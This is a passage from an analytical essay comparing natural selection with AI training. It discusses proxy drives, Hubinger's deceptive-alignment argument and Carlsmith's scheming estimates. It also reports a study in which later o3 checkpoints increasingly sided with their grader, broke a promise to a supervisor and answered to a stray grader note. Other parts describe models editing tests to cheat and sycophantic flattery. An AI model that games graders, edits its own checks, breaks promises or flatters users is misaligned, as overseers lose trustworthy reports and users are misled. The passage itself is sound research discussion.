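Stich finds the argument from learning powerful but not decisive, because people also have belief-like states that are very hard to change. He calls them *sub-doxastic*. If the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, for example, speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and holding a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they talk. Some psychologists think infants are born with assumptions about physical objects that still affect their judgements after they learn better theories. If Beth's expectation that helping will relieve her distress is of this kind, a bad month won't remove it, and her desire to help, though still instrumental, will be as durable as Ann's.

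In a 2011 reassessment, the philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson, arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of his conclusions. Stich's objections don't all succeed, but they do show that love isn't the only way to make parental care dependable, because beliefs that parents can't change could also do so. The comparison with fear undermines the arguments about how strongly parents feel, and the argument for a second motive can't be judged without some estimate of that motive's drawbacks. The argument from learning supports a narrower conclusion than before, giving reason to doubt that parents are hedonists whose care rests on ordinary beliefs.

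Stich's remedy is also limited, because a fixed expectation that helping will end her distress doesn't prevent Beth from believing that a drink would end it too. To be as dependable as Ann, she would need a fixed conviction that she will feel bad unless she helps, whatever else she does. But she would then help in practically every situation in which Ann would, so selection could no longer favour one over the other for her behaviour. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are selfish. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) went further and argued that even if people are sometimes altruists, evolution alone may not explain why.

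The argument from learning works better against Cora. She feeds the baby only because she believes it will spread her genes, so she would stop if she wrongly came to believe the baby was not hers. A father with her goal could abandon his own child over a false rumour. A belief that no evidence could change would solve this problem, but it would also remove the main benefit of a fitness goal, which is the ability to change course when an action no longer serves one's genes.

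To decide whether to help another animal, Cora would also have to weigh many factors. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) lists some that determine whether helping increases fitness: how closely related the two animals are, how likely the other is to return the favour, and whether others punish those who refuse to help. Each can be hard to estimate, and combining them is harder. Piccinini and Schulz conclude that selection must favour shortcuts that work well enough most of the time, such as a simple inborn rule to help offspring in need.

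### When a motive makes a difference

Motives that usually lead to the same behaviour can still differ in fitness if they lead to different behaviour often enough. Suppose one childhood in 50 includes a crisis in which the parent could escape her distress without helping. If Beth escapes half the time, and half of the babies she leaves die, she loses one child in 200 that Ann would have saved. At that rate, parents like Ann would double in number relative to parents like Beth in about 140 generations, or some 3,500 years.

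Very rare situations have too little effect on average reproduction for selection to favour one motive over another. In a breeding population of 10,000, luck outweighs any advantage much smaller than about one part in 20,000. Our ancestors never encountered sperm banks, so two motives could lead people to use them in completely different ways without selection having favoured either.

Psychologists can create unusual situations on purpose. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a young woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and asked whether they would take her place. Some students could leave soon if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. Among those who could leave, 91 per cent of the students told that the woman was like them offered to help, but only 18 per cent of those told that she was different. Among those who had to stay, the figures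 were 82 and 64 per cent. Students who felt little in common with her seem mostly to have wanted to end their own discomfort, as Beth does.

Each group had only 11 students, and a student who left might still have expected to feel guilty. Sober and Wilson considered experiments like this inconclusive because a hedonist could explain the results by expected guilt or something similar. Batson replied that other experiments had already ruled those explanations out. Either way, the results are evidence about what people want, not about which motive selection favoured.

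Speed can also matter, since an emergency leaves no time to reason about descendants. The energy such reasoning uses probably matters less, because a brain that can plan already has most of the machinery for it.

These differences sometimes favor a fitness goal. Cora could do better than Ann whenever she had good enough information about what would happen to her descendants, but ancestral parents seldom had such information.

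A motive can also affect fitness when other people detect it. In 1988 the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as love can be valuable because they make people trustworthy. Someone who stays with a partner only while it benefits her genes will leave when a better prospect appears, so a partner who can detect her motive will prefer someone else. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues found experimental support for part of this idea. People placed more trust in those who agreed to help without checking what it would cost them, and participants were less likely to check the cost when others would know they had checked.

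Selection still acts on results in these cases, because the results depend on how other people respond to the signs of a motive. Cora would suffer no penalty if she could fake love perfectly, but faking it for years in front of a husband and a family is harder than feeling it. This explanation applies best to humans, who constantly talk about one another's motives, and it can't account for proxy drives in solitary animals.

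### Whether selection had a target at all

This discussion assumes that it makes sense to ask why selection didn't produce a fitness goal. Kaj Sotala (2023) argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He therefore thinks people are confused when they frame the question, as they often do, by saying that evolution optimized humans for fitness and failed to make them want it.

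His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. She starts with 100 moths, in which 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 40 per cent are the dark one. She lets all the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the number of pale copies rises from 120 to 5,400 and the number of dark copies from 80 to 2,600. The pale version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5, so the pale version's share grows to 67.5 per cent. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness, since whatever she chose would have had the higher fitness.

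Sotala argues that the same is true in nature, where the favoured trait keeps changing. In England, dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade out its neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports his main point from within biology. It examines four definitions of fitness, argues that each can measure how intense selection is, and concludes that the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness".

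The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of this but replied that the traits are not arbitrary. The breeder could pick a colour at random, and her choice would determine the moths' fitness. In nature, the moths' surroundings determine which colour helps them survive and reproduce, so pale wings spread at some times and dark wings at others.

Gao is right that the changes have a common cause, but selection still doesn't aim at fitness. Changing conditions are also a weak reason not to expect a fitness goal. One inherited trait can suit different conditions, as when snowshoe hares turn white in winter and brown in summer. An animal that wanted reproductive success and knew how to get it would adjust to far more than the seasons. The more conditions changed, the more useful such a goal could be.

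Sotala also argues that people have kept the drives selection gave them. He lists separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and thinks that people have always weighed these against other things. Foragers had ways of limiting their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, parents killed the newborn after 54 of the 141 births that researchers recorded. A commenter objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Sotala agreed that the two are not equivalent, but they don't need to be for his broader point that people wanted other things besides children well before modern contraception.

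It is hard to say exactly which desire people were selected to have. For example, ancestral parents who wanted to raise their genetic children usually behaved the same way as parents who wanted to raise the babies they lived with. If we choose how to describe the selected desire after seeing what people want now, we can always say that they still want what they were selected to want.

A later discussion, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, compares organisms that could count as selection's greatest successes. The most successful by number of individuals is a tiny marine bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, with about 10²⁸ members. By weight it is probably trees, and by energy use, algae and grasses. These comparisons can't show what selection targets, because fitness is a comparison of variants within a population, not of whole species. Still, as a reply in the same discussion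 argues, a learning process that rewards something need not produce a learner that wants it, even if the learner understands both the reward and the process.

Sotala accepts that a behaviour can persist after it stops having the effect for which it spread. He objects to the stronger claim that people's behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured. If he is right that selection had no target, it can't have failed to install one. But a desire for reproductive success is a possible trait, as dark wings are, and people with that desire could have left more descendants than people without it. We can therefore ask why the desire didn't spread through the population without assuming that evolution had a goal.

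## Which part of machine training corresponds to natural selection

How far the explanations of proxy drives apply to a trained AI model depends on which part of its training we compare with natural selection. Some researchers compare gradient descent with evolution, and a network's parameters with a genome. Others compare gradient descent with a person's learning over a lifetime, and evolution with the developers' choice of training data, reward function and network architecture.

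| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' choices |
| Genome | Trained parameters | Training code |
| Learning during life | Adapting to a prompt | Gradient descent |
| Adult brain's connections | Temporary activity while the model runs | Trained parameters |

### Training as evolution

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares liken AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Developers specify the results they want, and gradient descent finds parameters that produce them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust a system's internals until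 its outward behaviour meets a requirement.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman makes the same comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, based on how much data training needs. He points out that a language model trains on far more text than any person could read, yet a person can pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples. A trained model can do this too if the examples are in its prompt, and this *in-context learning* leaves its parameters unchanged. Buckman therefore compares in-context learning with human learning, and the slow, expensive training before it with evolution.

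He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a model begins a conversation knowing far more than a newborn baby, and large models have more parameters than human DNA could store. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times the size of the human genome.

### Training as a lifetime

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the code that engineers write to train a program, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes points out that people designed all the well-known learning algorithms. He expects this to continue because such algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take too long to run for an automatic search through millions of candidates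 to be practical.

Two years later, the AI researcher Quintin Pope drew the same comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He matches the network's parameters to the brain's connections, since both store what the learner has picked up from experience. In a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and everything those brains learned is lost unless people have passed it on through culture. No developer would train a model for a billion steps, make one small change to its design and then delete it.

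Pope uses this to reinterpret the ice cream example. Each modern person starts life with a largely untrained brain, tries ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more. Nobody learned what to eat in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one. In machine-learning terms, ancestral and modern people are two training runs on different data, so we should expect them to like different foods. Their different tastes are poor evidence about how a single trained model will behave in a new situation.

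This is a good account of how someone comes to like ice cream. Pope draws the practical lesson that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, which is harder than it sounds. He admits that developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. One commenter objected that developers choose a reward mechanism, not each reward. If a system keeps learning after release, the mechanism could reward things its developers never considered, just as a taste for sugar rewards eating ice cream. Another commenter suggested collecting the system's experiences and retraining it only under supervision. That would help, but the developers would still have to notice which behaviour was bad.

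Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood his related remark that AI systems do not get smarter as they run. He had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did not improve with use, so he was comparing a human lifetime to one use of a finished model. Pope answered that developers could update a model during use, and that researchers had already built systems that learn this way.

The two sides also seem to disagree about the role of lifetime learning in people. Answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, whereas Cosmides and Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Cosmides and Tooby. If genes supply much of an adult's motivation, selection shaped it fairly directly, as gradient descent shapes a model's behaviour. Pope's comparison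 is better if genes supply mainly a learning system and some rewards.

Pope concludes that evolution gives no evidence about how AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that his standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the causes are never quite the same. Byrnes shares many of Pope's doubts but still accepts evolution as a good example of how training on a reward can fail to produce a learner that wants that reward.

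*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers, who choose rewards and training data, to dog breeders, who chose which animals reproduced and where they lived. Breeders usually got the behaviour they selected for, although they had to wait for useful variation to appear. The comparison captures the developers' control better than wild evolution does, but breeders, like natural selection, could change a dog's brain only by changing which genes it inherited.

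### Changing the parameters directly

Natural selection changes a genome, the genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns from experience. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce the model's behaviour. This difference matters whichever comparison one prefers, because two of the obstacles to encoding an abstract goal depend on the genome.

Machine training largely avoids the genomic bottleneck, because gradient descent doesn't have to compress what it finds into a short set of instructions for building a network. The training code is short, like a genome, but the training data can supply the detail the code leaves out.

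The addressing problem changes too. Developers who want a model to give honest answers can't write code that refers to its concept of honesty, because they don't know in advance which neurons will represent it. But if they score its answers, gradient descent can strengthen the influence of the neurons that helped produce the honest ones, wherever those neurons are. In Byrnes's theory of human social drives, predictors solve the problem in a similar way by learning which concepts to use. Neither method guarantees the right concept. If honest answers in training were always the ones the developers liked, gradient descent could equally well strengthen a concept of what developers like.

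Yudkowsky and Soares see a danger in the extra capacity. They suggest that people evolved to care about honesty partly because a few genes couldn't contain a complete guide to when lying is safe, and real honesty was a simpler way to make people seem trustworthy. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational habits, so it has less need for such a shortcut. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats the same capacity as a reason for hope, because a network can hold complex human concepts that no breeder could put into a dog's genome. But a network with room for a concept of human welfare also has room for many substitutes, so capacity alone doesn't settle which view is right.

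### How a gradient assigns credit

A woman can't tell from a birth which of her earlier actions helped, while gradient descent calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. For example, a network might multiply its input by one parameter, *a*, and then multiply the result by another, *b*. If the input is 2, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the output is 3. If the correct answer is 4, the squared error is (3 − 4)² = 1.

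The gradient lists how fast the error *E* would change if each parameter increased slightly:

∂*E*/∂*a* = 2(3 − 4) × 0.5 × 2 = −2

∂*E*/∂*b* = 2(3 − 4) × 6 = −12

Both numbers are negative, so raising either parameter would reduce the error, and raising *b* would reduce it six times as fast. The training program changes each parameter θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η ∂*E*/∂θ,

where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.01, *a* rises to 3.02 and *b* to 0.62. The output becomes about 3.74, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.07.

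The same calculation works for billions of parameters. Testing them one at a time would require running Llama 3.1 405B about 405 billion extra times for a single update. *Backpropagation*, the standard method, works backwards from the error and calculates the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as running the network two more times.

In pretraining, the model also gets a correction for every word, or part of a word, that it predicts, and it makes trillions of predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the human genome per generation, and that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than selection does in a thousand generations. A training run can therefore detect differences far too small to show up in one parent's few births, which makes the small-sample argument against a fitness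 goal much weaker for a machine.

### When selection and gradient descent are equivalent

Buckman also mentions a mathematical connection between evolution and gradient descent. Suppose a program adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. If the error falls, it keeps the change. If the error rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β determines how strict the selection is. For tiny changes this probability is close to 1 − βΔ, so the program rejects a change more often the more harm it does. Averaged over all possible changes, the result is

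average step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient.

This is the gradient descent rule with βσ²/2 as the learning rate. The factor of one-half appears because half of all tiny random changes are harmful. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic show that a similar equivalence holds, in a limiting case, between a class of evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples.

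The average doesn't show how much slower selection is than backpropagation. In a network with a million parameters, only about a thousandth of a typical random change points along the gradient, and the rest is noise. Selection needs a great many trials to average out that noise, while backpropagation calculates the direction in a single pass.

Proofs of this kind also rely on assumptions that real evolution breaks:

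- The measure of fitness never changes, although the best colour for a peppered moth depended on the soot.
- The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers, whereas DNA is a sequence of discrete units that can grow or shrink.
- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- There is only one lineage, and its members don't mix their genes. Some versions allow a large interbreeding population, but then no part of it can split off into a new species.

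Critics of one such proof pointed out that the size and randomness of the steps still differ from those of ordinary gradient descent. But even an exact equivalence would not make parameters more like genes, because it would describe how selection changes a list of numbers, and a genome would still have to build a brain before it could affect behaviour.

### One score for a long task

Credit assignment is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model may take thousands of steps and receive one score at the end. A simple method changes each parameter by

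η (*R* − *R̄*) Σ ∂ log π(*aₜ*)/∂θ,

where *R* is the attempt's score, *R̄* is the average score for that task, and π(*aₜ*) is the probability the model gave to the step it took at time *t*. The gradient shows exactly which parameters made each step likely. But *R* − *R̄* is the same for every step, so a successful attempt makes its useless steps more likely along with its useful ones.

Over enough attempts, the useless steps turn up as often in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel. Pope gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which became a very strong Go player using only the results of finished games. Like AlphaZero, it learned to judge positions, which helped with credit assignment because it could compare moves before a game ended. Go also has exact rules for who has won. Pope notes that nobody can score millions of attempts at scientific research so easily.

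Some tasks give almost no feedback at first. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the training program compares 16 attempts at a time, all 16 will fail about 98 per cent of the time. Every score then equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. Long tasks also limit the number of attempts. A thousand copies of a model can finish about 43 million attempts in a month if each takes a minute, but only 30,000 if each takes a day.

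A commenter on Pope's second essay asked whether training models to reason at great length makes evolution a better comparison again, since a long chain of reasoning with one update at the end resembles a lifetime. Another replied that the training program can use everything the model wrote, but selection can't copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its parameters after each attempt, so it doesn't start over like a newborn.

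In 2021, Byrnes wrote that evolution might be a fair comparison after all if training produced a model that began with extensive knowledge and could keep building on it without further changes to its parameters. He thought this unlikely, partly because training puts less pressure on a model that already knows a lot to develop ways of learning more. Models that can work through an unfamiliar problem in their own notes are somewhat closer to what he described.

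If training is like a lifetime, developers also get little feedback on their designs, because they can afford only a few full-sized training runs. Byrnes calculates that an automatic search over designs would get only dozens of bits of information if each run took months, compared with the gigabytes used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. But developers can test ideas on smaller models and investigate why a run went wrong. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained using 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

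## Drives before intelligence in animals, knowledge before objectives in language models

Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that this habit had to evolve long before any squirrel could understand winter. Squirrels' ancestors were already starving in winter, and those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to spread its genes would have needed concepts of winter, food and mating, and some idea of how they are connected, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could evolve.

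There is good evidence that squirrels don't need to understand what they are doing when they bury nuts. The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food in bare cages, so they had never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the hard floor, pushed the nuts down with their noses and made covering movements with their paws, although there was nothing to cover them with.

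Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a planning squirrel is possible, and think it would probably do better because it could choose hiding places that were safer and easier to remember. They mention studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts. But a brain that could plan would need more food, which is a serious disadvantage for an animal that is short of food in winter.

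The order matters because intelligence evolved in animals that already had drives. A slightly better memory for places helps a squirrel that already hoards nuts, and slightly better planning helps a hunter who is already hungry. Each improvement could spread because it helped animals get what they already wanted, so greater intelligence did not require a new goal.

### Why the drives stayed

Once people could reason about their descendants, selection could in principle have replaced their drives with a fitness goal, but there may not have been enough time. If people could think about distant descendants 100,000 years ago, about 4,000 generations have passed since then. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage takes about 1,000 generations to reach a frequency of 50 per cent, if chance doesn't eliminate it early on. That leaves time for a few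 such changes. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, spread through much of Europe in less than 10,000 years. But 4,000 generations is probably too few to rebuild human motivation through many changes, each of which depends on the one before.

A fitness goal would also have added little, because the drives still worked well enough that it would have changed only occasional decisions. If its advantage was 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would have taken about 10,000 generations to spread as widely, or 250,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed. Modern contraception has made the drives much less reliable at producing descendants, but only for the last few generations.

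Removing the old drives gradually would also have been unsafe, since weaker hunger would have harmed anyone whose reasoning couldn't yet make up for it.

Even a species of excellent planners would need drives for its young. A newborn can't reason, so it needs hunger to make it cry and suck. A toddler learns about stairs and hot stoves partly through pain. Drives therefore come first in humans, as they do in the squirrel, and every person wants things years before understanding what they are good for.

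However, this explains children's drives better than adults'. Selection can control when a motivation appears or fades, as shown by the newborn's sucking reflex, which fades within months, and sexual desire, which mostly arrives at puberty. Hunger could likewise have faded once people were old enough to plan their meals. But losing it would have been worthwhile only if adults rarely misjudged how much to eat, and Samuelson and Swinkels showed that an inherited taste is useful to anyone who makes such mistakes.

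### Concepts before aims

Language models learn in roughly the opposite order. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text in which people discuss honesty, give each other advice, sit exams, test software and explain machine learning. It has to learn a good deal about all of these to predict the text well. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. By that point the model already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness, graders and reward, whereas a squirrel has no concept of winter when it first stores food.

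In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk about how training might shape a model's aims, Hubinger (2022) described language models as gaining knowledge before objectives. At the time, developers spent far more computing power on pretraining than on later training, and he thought pretraining was mostly learning about the world. He said language models already knew a lot about how training works, because they had to predict machine learning papers, but he did not think they knew that they were in training themselves. Companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, although *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining still typically uses most of the computing power and data.

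The same paper warns against treating a pretrained model as a neutral store of knowledge. It cites evidence that models resist later training and tend to revert to behaviour they picked up in pretraining. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, mentions an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which training a model on documents about AI systems that cheat for reward made it more likely to cheat. A model can therefore absorb habits as well as concepts before its developers train it towards the particular aims they have in mind.

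### Attaching a motive to a concept

Hubinger argued that this order gives training an easy way to change what a model pursues. He imagined a model that starts with crude proxies for what its developers want, then learns enough about the world to represent their wishes more accurately than the proxies do. A small change that let this knowledge guide the model's actions would then improve its score. Training would gradually strengthen that connection, and the old proxies would lose their influence. He called the connection a *pointer* because it would link to a concept the model already had instead of duplicating it.

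The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made rough estimates of what this would cost. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, began with a model of a trillion parameters, and supposed that it uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up no more than a million parameters on average:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000.

That is only a millionth of the model. But a model that understands honesty needs those parameters whether or not it values honesty, so only the pointer's parameters are extra. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion, takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the pointer would need 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Picking one out of 10,000 concepts would take only 14 bits.

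Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact figure. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in something like a numbered list, or whether some concepts are easier to turn into aims than others. But even if the connection took up a million times more of the network than he estimated, it would still be a tiny part of it. The squirrel's ancestors would have needed a far larger change, because they lacked the concepts as well as the connection.

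*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on training models with human feedback, argues that the genome had no simple way to make a person value genetic fitness more, whereas a model that understands kindness should contain something that training can strengthen. One objection is that people have long understood what grandchildren are without evolving a strong wish for as many as possible. This is weaker evidence about language models, because gradient descent can directly change the connections to a concept.

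The pointer could also point to the wrong thing. Hubinger compared the model to a duckling that has imprinted on a person and keeps following them even if it later learns what a mother is. A model could similarly learn to follow the instructions of one person, the instructions of the head of the company, or the contents of a certain computer file. These might all lead to the same behaviour in ordinary training. Hubinger thought it would take a long series of corrections to settle on the right one.

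### Two aims within reach

If training can easily turn a model's concepts into goals, it could produce the goal the developers intend, but it could also produce the goal of scoring well. A pretrained model has a concept of honesty, and it also has concepts of graders and their mistakes. Suppose a grader rewards honest answers and catches every lie. A model with the goal of being honest and one with the goal of scoring well will give the same answers, so training will not favour either. If the grader sometimes misses a lie or rewards a pleasing falsehood, the model with the goal of scoring well will get higher scores.

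Carlsmith's arithmetic can't show which aim training will produce, because it implies that both take little to specify. The same holds for aims unrelated to the task. Hubinger worried most about a model that keeps one of its crude proxies but comes to care about it over the long term. Such a model would have a reason to score well in training so that it could pursue that proxy later, and he thought training could produce it more easily than a model with a correct pointer.

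Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a system can understand what its developers intend without adopting it as a goal. He considers Agent-3, a fictional future system that understands people's intentions as well as a person does. The main argument that Agent-3 would pursue reward is that any other goal will sometimes lead it to score lower, and training will then push it closer to pursuing reward. But such conflicts might be rare, training eventually ends, and most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their own brain's reward system.

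He and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely various aims were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. A system can have several aims, so the columns don't add up to 100 per cent.

| Aim | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
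| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward | 50% | 80% | 50% |

In April 2025, three people who worked closely together gave estimates for reward that differed by a factor of ten. At the time, there was little direct evidence about whether reinforcement learning moves a model towards its grader.

### How o3 came to side with its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research examined whether a model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. They tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems, using four versions saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

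The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented a claim about what the grader rewarded as true. They didn't put the claim in the model's instructions because capable models often suspect that such a statement is a test. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the claim, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

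A single belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted style X and users wanted style Y, and another copy learned the reverse. Their measure was

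gap = rate of X when the grader wants X − rate of X when the grader wants Y.

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. One that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. There were three pairs of styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Four parties make six pairs, so each version of o3 needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 separately trained copies. Højmark and colleagues then gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

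On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. In disagreements that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, the gaps changed much less. This counts against the idea that later versions had just become more responsive to anything they read in the documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

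The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

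| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise almost that often before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though it had also learned that its developers preferred the opposite. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. In a second test, the model had to choose between falsifying a report and accepting bad consequences, and the early and late versions differed in a similar way.

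A summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case that involved no invented documents. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

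### How far the o3 result goes

The method has passed some checks. The researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the measurement mostly identified the right party. It failed mainly on the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four kinds of task. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding any program that passed its tests, which led the models to cheat by editing the tests. On one style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

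Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions of o3 had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so had more chance to remember them. They concluded that neither these nor the other explanations they checked adequately accounted for the trend. Any difference in how convincing the invented documents about each party were can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every version read the same documents.

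The result has more important limits. It comes from a single training run of one family of models, without the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models, and mostly from short coding tasks. The method also can't show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake, because a model protecting some other aim, as Hubinger feared, would follow the grader too. The result doesn't show that the grader was the strongest influence on the model either, because the researchers compared only four parties and left out other influences, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

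Even so, the result fits the order argument well. The early version could also learn what the grader rewarded, but that knowledge affected its behaviour much less. In this run at least, the model already had the concept of what the grader rewards, and that concept gained more influence over its behaviour during reinforcement learning.

### Flattery as a shallow drive

Having the concepts first doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour straight away, which can be a simple impulse even in a model that knows a great deal. They think a future system could develop many shallow drives and keep some of them as it becomes more intelligent, as people kept the taste for sugar. They describe this as one of several ways its aims could go wrong.

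Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. A model that wanted to help people would praise them when praise was useful and stop when it did harm. But training often rewarded flattery, and the two writers suggest that models ended up with something like a basic urge to flatter, similar to the squirrel's urge to hoard. The urge does the most damage when a user is at risk of psychosis and the model keeps agreeing with their delusions.

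Feedback seems to strengthen flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But feedback can't be the only cause, because in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large language models tended to repeat users' political and philosophical views back to them about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. Those models must have learned this in pretraining, perhaps because people who talk to each other online often agree.

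A model that has learned to consider its grader might also flatter people because it expects their approval to raise its score. It would have no urge to flatter and would stop if it came to believe that graders penalized flattery, whereas a model with a shallow drive or a habit from pretraining would probably continue. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* includes no experiment that separates these possibilities, and it sometimes describes models as having an impulse to flatter and sometimes as doing whatever earns a thumbs-up.

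The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help separate them. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward flattery while users dislike it, teach another copy the reverse, and compare how much each flatters. When a reader asked in an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether the technique could measure sycophancy, a member of the team replied that it probably could, but that they had not explored such uses much.

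## Whether gradient descent prefers cheap cues

A model with a basic tendency to flatter and a model that works out what its grader wants can earn the same score. Flattery seems simpler, so training might find it first. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a search or training process to find simple solutions before complex ones that fit equally well. If gradient descent has this bias, trained models may acquire proxies for much the same reason animals did, which is that a cue is easier to encode than an abstract goal. But researchers use "simple" in at least four senses, and a solution that is simple in one sense may not be simple in the others.

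### Four meanings of "simple"

| What "simple" means | Closest counterpart in evolution |
|---|---|
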